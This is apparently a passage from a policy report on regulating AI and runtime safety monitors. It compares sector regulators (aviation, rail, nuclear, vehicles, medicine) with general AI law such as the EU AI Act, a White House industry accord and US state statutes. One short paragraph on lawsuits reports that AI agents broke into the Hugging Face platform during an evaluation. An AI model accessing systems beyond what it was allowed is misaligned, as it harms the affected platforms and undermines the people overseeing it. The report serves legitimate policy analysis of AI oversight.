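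Software is also hard to insure because one fault can affect every customer at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 shuttles, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a claim in a year, it expects one claim a year, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the claims instead come only from a faulty update that occurs once in 20 years and causes 20 crashes, the average is still one a year, but the insurer faces a 5 percent chance each year of having to pay €60 million. Recording software versions helps an insurer see how many customers share this risk, but does not reduce it.

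Limits on insurance cover further weaken the incentive. California requires companies with autonomous-vehicle permits to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. That is less than an eighth of Tesla's share of the compensatory damages in Benavides. Florida law generally does not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so an insurer would have had no reason to factor the $200 million punitive award into its premiums. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Abraham and Schwarcz argue more generally that insurers often do little to make their customers safer.

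Insurers can also reduce their losses by limiting what courts award. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63 percent of US property and casualty insurance, signed the Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla. Its position shows that insurers who want predictable liability do not always want stricter monitoring, though the association may sincerely believe that large verdicts discourage safety technology.

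Insurance seems most useful for enforcing simple duties that a law has already defined. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The policy can exclude the insured person's own injuries if that person knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. Insurers do not need years of loss data to check whether an update was installed or a log is complete. They do not yet have the evidence to decide how sensitive the shuttle's monitor should be.

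## Whether safety-critical sectors will set the rules first

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices can already take a dangerous product out of use, while most laws about AI in general are only a few years old. This suggests that safety-critical sectors will settle their requirements for runtime assurance and accountability before lawmakers settle them for AI in general.

No government or regulator appears to have formally forecast that safety-critical sectors will set the rules first. The nearest official statement is a recommendation in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which advises Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. The framework does not predict when these bodies will make rules, and Holland & Knight (2026)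 explain that it creates no legal obligations and does not direct agencies to regulate.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models write safety cases like those already common in aviation and nuclear power. Borrowing this method from safety-critical sectors doesn't imply that those sectors will finish their own AI rules first. The National Academies come closest to making a prediction, which mostly suggests that the sectors won't lead. Outside road vehicles, they expect new "horizontal" regulation, which applies across sectors, to drive the more influential work on standards for machine learning.

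### The case for the sectors

Sector regulators already have legal powers and staff who know the equipment. When California suspended Cruise's permits, for example, the company's driverless taxis had to stop within hours. A new AI authority first has to get such powers from a legislature, hire experts and decide what counts as dangerous.

That last task is much easier for a product with one use. A regulator can require a driverless shuttle to stop before it hits an obstacle, and anyone can check whether it did. It is hard to write an equivalent rule for a language model that both drafts contracts and answers medical questions. Harm in transport is also easy to count. Authorities know roughly how many people die per million flights or per billion kilometres driven, so they can tell whether a new system raises the death rate.

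Safety-critical sectors also have standards to build on. The National Academies list ISO 26262 for road vehicle electronics, ISO 14971 for risk management in medical devices, and several others that regulators already use. Investigators collect incident reports under existing law, and insurers can check compliance with simple duties such as keeping a complete log.

Companies' incentives may matter even more. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a learned landing system until an authority accepts some way of showing that it is safe, so the manufacturer has a reason to want a rule. A company that sells a general-purpose model usually needs nobody's approval and finds it convenient to have no rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) similarly describes regulation in such sectors as enabling innovation by assuring people that products are safe to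 use.

### Nuclear power and rail

Two sectors required runtime assurance long before anyone proposed machine learning for them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria for water-cooled reactors require a protection system that starts a shutdown automatically, before the fuel passes its design limits. This system must be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working when they fail. It corresponds to the highly assured shutdown system that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend as a pattern for AI.

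Each operating licence also sets safety limits, for example on pressure in the cooling system. If a reactor exceeds one, the commission's rules say the operator must shut it down, notify the commission and wait for permission before restarting. Accountability is unusually clear because the licence names the responsible company and the limit is numerical. The limits apply whether a person, conventional software or a neural network was controlling the plant.

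Nuclear regulators have been much less specific about AI itself. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian authorities published joint principles for using AI in nuclear applications, but these are only guidance. The older rules may change, since an executive order of May 2025 gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to revise its regulations.

Railways show how long a runtime rule can take. In September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring "positive train control" on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic materials. An onboard computer calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

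This system works like the shuttle's monitor, but a train brakes more weakly. A train travelling at 20 m/s that can slow down by only 0.25 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 0.25) = 800 m to stop, so the computer has to act long before the driver could see some of the dangers ahead. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

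The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it, and the railways did not finish equipping the required lines, about 57,500 miles, until December 2020. Engineers had understood the danger for decades and knew how to calculate a stopping distance, yet Congress passed the law only after a disaster, and carrying it out took another 12 years. This is evidence against expecting sector expertise to lead to quick rules.

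Positive train control also responds only to what is in its data, such as signals and speed limits, so it doesn't detect a lorry stuck on a level crossing. A driverless train would need perception for that, and the railways' existing rules are of little use for judging a learned obstacle detector.

### The case for general rules

A general-purpose model can be used in several sectors at once. It might summarise patients' notes, help mechanics find a maintenance procedure and advise a railway controller, so one faulty update could affect all three. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that failures in the design of such models can spread to the products and services that rely on them.

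Separate regulators may also miss a fault that they could detect together. Suppose ten sectors each normally record four incidents a month involving the model, and an update raises the true rate to six. A regulator that sees six incidents has little reason for alarm, because about 21 percent of normal months would have at least six. The ten sets of reports combined would show 60 incidents instead of 40. If incidents are independent, chance alone would produce 60 or more in only about one month in 500.

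A sector regulator may also lack authority over the model's supplier. A medical regulator can recall a device that contains the model, but it usually can't regulate how the supplier trained the model or other companies' products that use it. The device maker could promise to provide the supplier's evidence, but it can't always obtain it, as the disputes over federal contract terms showed.

Sector standards can also be slow to develop, and they can depend on general ones. The National Academies say that neither regulation nor standard-setting is particularly fast, especially when countries seek common requirements. They also warn that methods for conventional software may be inadequate for generative AI. In late 2023, a working group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC began a general specification for using AI in safety functions. The National Academies expect it to become a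 foundation for later standards in road vehicles, machinery and industrial processes. If they are right, some sectors will have to wait for general rules before completing their own.

The argument is strongest for duties that concern the model itself, such as security, testing and incident reports, which the supplier can perform once for every sector. It does not mean that a general regulator should decide how far from an obstacle a shuttle must start to brake.

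### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect first, on 2 August 2025. Suppliers must document their models and give technical information to companies that build products on them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine suppliers for breaches since 2 August 2026, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

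By contrast, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

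According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the reasons were that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. In this case the general rules were slow too, although their supporters criticise the sectors for slowness.

Some products will be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements for longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a ventilator type in July 2028, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. The ventilator must still satisfy medical device law. The exemption gives manufacturers certainty, but it could also discourage them from improving a model, since the requirements would apply after a significant change.

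Even when the high-risk duties apply, they will only partly require runtime assurance. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to make a system robust. Organisations using a system must monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act therefore gives people a way to stop a system without generally requiring the system to stop itself. If a remote operator needs six seconds to respond, a shuttle moving at 10 m/s will travel 60 metres before the operator presses the button.

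The Act also divides industries into two groups. Makers of medical devices, lifts and toys must meet its high-risk requirements directly, alongside the law for their own product. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to aircraft, road vehicles and trains, and the EU introduces the substance of the high-risk requirements through each sector's own rules.

The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the second group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring in use and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

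Aviation was already in the second group and stays there. When the Commission adopts rules for AI safety components in aircraft, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and methods of approval. The 2026 regulation extends this duty to more parts of aviation law. EASA can therefore keep its own approval route based on learning assurance, although the AI Act influences the content of its rules.

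More sectors may gain similar freedom. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new power for the Commission to limit an AI Act requirement where the law governing a product already gives equivalent protection. It also describes a narrower meaning of "safety component", under which an AI system that only improves convenience or performance does not perform a safety function. The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system performs one.

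That last change could leave out the most dangerous part of a machine built with runtime assurance. In a factory vehicle, the monitor that stops the vehicle for a worker clearly has a safety purpose, but the learned planner it supervises may be there only to move goods faster. If authorities looked only at stated purposes, they might classify the reliable monitor as high-risk but not the planner, which creates most of the danger. They should consider what happens when the planner fails, whatever its stated purpose.

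European legislators wrote many of the requirements in a general law, then left aviation, vehicles, rail and now machinery to apply them through their own systems. Asking only which law came first is misleading in those sectors, because the later sector rule may contain requirements from the earlier general law.

### The White House accord

The most prominent general commitment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

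Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
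4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The first layer includes monitoring after deployment, so it covers behaviour in operation. But the accord does not specify what a monitor should measure, when it should raise an alarm or whether it should stop the model. Mascellino adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it.

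The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

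*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, has also told the companies to report incidents. These reports could help officials notice a fault that affects several sectors. But an instruction is weaker than a duty with a penalty, like the one NHTSA enforced when it fined Cruise for incomplete crash reports.

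Opinions on self-regulation differ sharply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the engineering professor Shri Narayanan, who thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The computer scientist Robin Jia doubts that the public should trust the companies so much, given their recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

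Narayanan's argument is somewhat convincing where nobody yet knows which technical control works best, because a detailed law could make companies keep a poor one. It is less convincing as a reason to leave out penalties, because a law could let companies choose their controls and still penalise them for concealing an incident or ignoring an auditor's findings.

The accord may still gain some legal weight. In a negligence case, a court could treat its four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies that mislead consumers, which might include a company that falsely said an auditor had checked its controls. The accord says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". For now the administration prefers cooperation, which the vice president defended on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White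 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### State laws and federal bills

State legislatures have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

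New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

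These laws cover how AI behaves in operation by requiring incident reports, but they do not require a monitor that switches to a backup. Their main purpose also differs from a transport regulator's. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A shuttle that injures one pedestrian is far below that threshold. The shuttle's camera model is also very unlikely to be a frontier model, since California's definition covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computation.

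Lawsuits may enforce safety duties before the new statutes do. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime law and argue that the AI agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Both cases concern what AI agents did while running, though during an evaluation rather than in a customer's product.

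Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give the government stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, introduce evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers.

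The SAFE AI Act probably comes closest to continuing approval, because evaluators inside a company could observe a model after its release. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, shortly before the EU's duties for AI in products.

In its March framework, by contrast, the White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to leave much of the work to existing regulators. If Congress agreed, safety-critical sectors might appear to set the rules first simply because the federal government had removed the competing state laws. Existing regulators would still have to write requirements for learned models, but NHTSA has instead been asking which vehicle standards it can remove.

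### Testing the expectation against the record

A rule makes a system safer in this sense only if a legislature or authority adopts it, its duties begin to apply, those duties require some protective action during operation, and someone enforces them. A rule can be adopted and begin to apply without affecting what a machine does in a dangerous situation.

| Rule | Adopted | Duties apply | Duty during operation | Consequence |
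|---|---|---|---|---|
| US positive train control | October 2008 | In full from December 2020 | Automatic braking | Civil penalties |
| UN rules on automated lane keeping | June 2020 | January 2021 | Handover to the driver, or an automatic stop | No approval without it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | Incident reports for the most capable models | Fines possible since August 2026 |
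| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring, and a way for people to stop the system | Fines once the duties apply |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Incident reports | Civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Incident reports | Fines once the duties apply |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed November 2025 | No date yet | Monitoring, and mitigation where needed | None yet |
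| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary | Monitoring during deployment | None announced |

The UN rules on lane keeping are the best evidence that safety-critical sectors will set the rules first. They govern cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The car must recognise when it is approaching the limits of what it can handle and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must carry out a manoeuvre to stop safely, which may start ten seconds after the request. In sudden danger, it must brake or swerve on its own. These rules made runtime assurance a condition of sale more than four years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. In August 2022 the EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles, including shuttles on predefined routes, that also require a safe manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches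 the edge of its operational domain.

However, the lane-keeping rules do not require a separate, simple monitor, as a Simplex design does. A manufacturer may use much of the same perception software to drive the car and to detect problems, so one misread scene could cause both functions to fail. The rules require the car to stop safely, but do not specify how an authority can be confident that a learned model will detect when stopping is necessary.

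Aviation is the best evidence against the expectation that safety-critical sectors will set the rules first. It has the strictest approval system and some of the oldest runtime protection, including the terrain and collision warnings that airliners must carry. Yet duties for general-purpose models have applied in the EU since August 2025, while aviation's specifications for machine learning are still a proposal. Strong regulatory powers do not lead to early AI rules when the regulator's usual method depends on requirements that a neural network lacks. For now, those powers mostly keep learned systems out of the most dangerous functions, which protects passengers but does not settle how to certify the systems.

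Safety-critical sectors were therefore first to require automatic protection, and they have by far the clearest record of stopping operations when something goes wrong. General rules were first to impose AI-specific duties on the companies that train the largest models. Whether the sectors set the rules first depends on which of these counts as setting the rules. The sectors' contribution seems more important for runtime assurance, since a published framework cannot itself intervene during operation, for example by braking a vehicle.

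### Five sectors in December 2026

| Sector | Approval before use | Runtime duty | Power to stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes, for every aircraft type | Terrain and collision warnings on airliners, but nothing settled for learned models | Authorities can ground a fleet | EASA's AI specifications are a proposal, and the industry standard ED-324 is a draft |
| Road vehicles | Yes in Europe. No federal approval in the US, though some states require permits | In Europe, automated vehicles must reach a safe stop. US federal rules rely on crash reports | Recalls, and suspension of approvals or permits | Lane-keeping rules apply, and wider UN rules should take effect in late January 2027 |
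| Medicine | Yes, for most higher-risk devices | Alarms on some devices, but no general US duty to monitor a model for drift | Recalls and withdrawal of approval | FDA guidance on monitoring is not binding, and the AI Act's product duties start in August 2028 |
| Nuclear power | Yes, through a licence for each plant | Automatic shutdown, separate from ordinary control | Regulators can order a shutdown and refuse a restart | Older protection rules apply to any controller, while the joint AI principles are guidance |
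| Rail | Yes in the EU for vehicles, and in the US for train control systems | Automatic braking on many main lines | Authorities can restrict or halt services | Train protection is compulsory on covered lines, and the AI Act leaves trains largely to rail law |

Runtime duties are strongest in sectors where engineers can state the danger as a limit, such as a reactor's maximum pressure or a train's stopping distance. Medicine has fewer such limits for its AI tools, because a wrong diagnosis often looks like an ordinary one. It also has many more products than nuclear power, and each hospital may use them differently.

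General law is therefore likely to contribute most in medicine. The AI Act's duties will apply to medical devices from August 2028, adding AI-specific requirements for logs and human oversight. In the United States, manufacturers could still be choosing for themselves how closely to monitor a model after release. In nuclear power, by contrast, existing rules could contain an unreliable learned controller, but they barely cover an AI tool that gives operators bad advice while the plant stays within its physical limits.

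### What would confirm or refute it

Several decisions with known dates could settle parts of the question. The wider UN rules on automated driving are expected in late January 2027, but their arrival alone would show only that a sector had adopted another rule. There would be stronger evidence that safety-critical sectors were setting the rules first if an authority used data from vehicles in service to restrict or suspend an approval before any general AI regulator took comparable action.

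EASA plans to adopt its AI specifications for aviation in 2027. If it does, and the Commission follows before August 2028 with binding rules that state when a learned component needs a monitor and a backup, aviation will be a second example of a safety-critical sector setting the rules first. A further delay would support the National Academies' view that sectors tend to follow general standards.

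Machinery will be harder to judge. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements into the machinery law almost word for word, general law will have determined their content, even though machinery authorities enforce them. If the new requirements specify how fast a robot must stop when a person enters its path, the sector will have added a rule that the general law lacks.

The expectation would prove wrong in the United States if Congress gave a general AI regulator power to halt models in operation while the FDA still relied on voluntary monitoring. It would also prove wrong in Europe if the Commission ordered a general-purpose model withdrawn because of harm in a hospital or railway control room that the sector's own regulator had been unable to stop. The accord's deadlines will provide much weaker evidence. By February 2027 it should be clear whether all six companies have auditors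 and internal standards, but only a failed audit would show whether anyone is prepared to stop a model in response.
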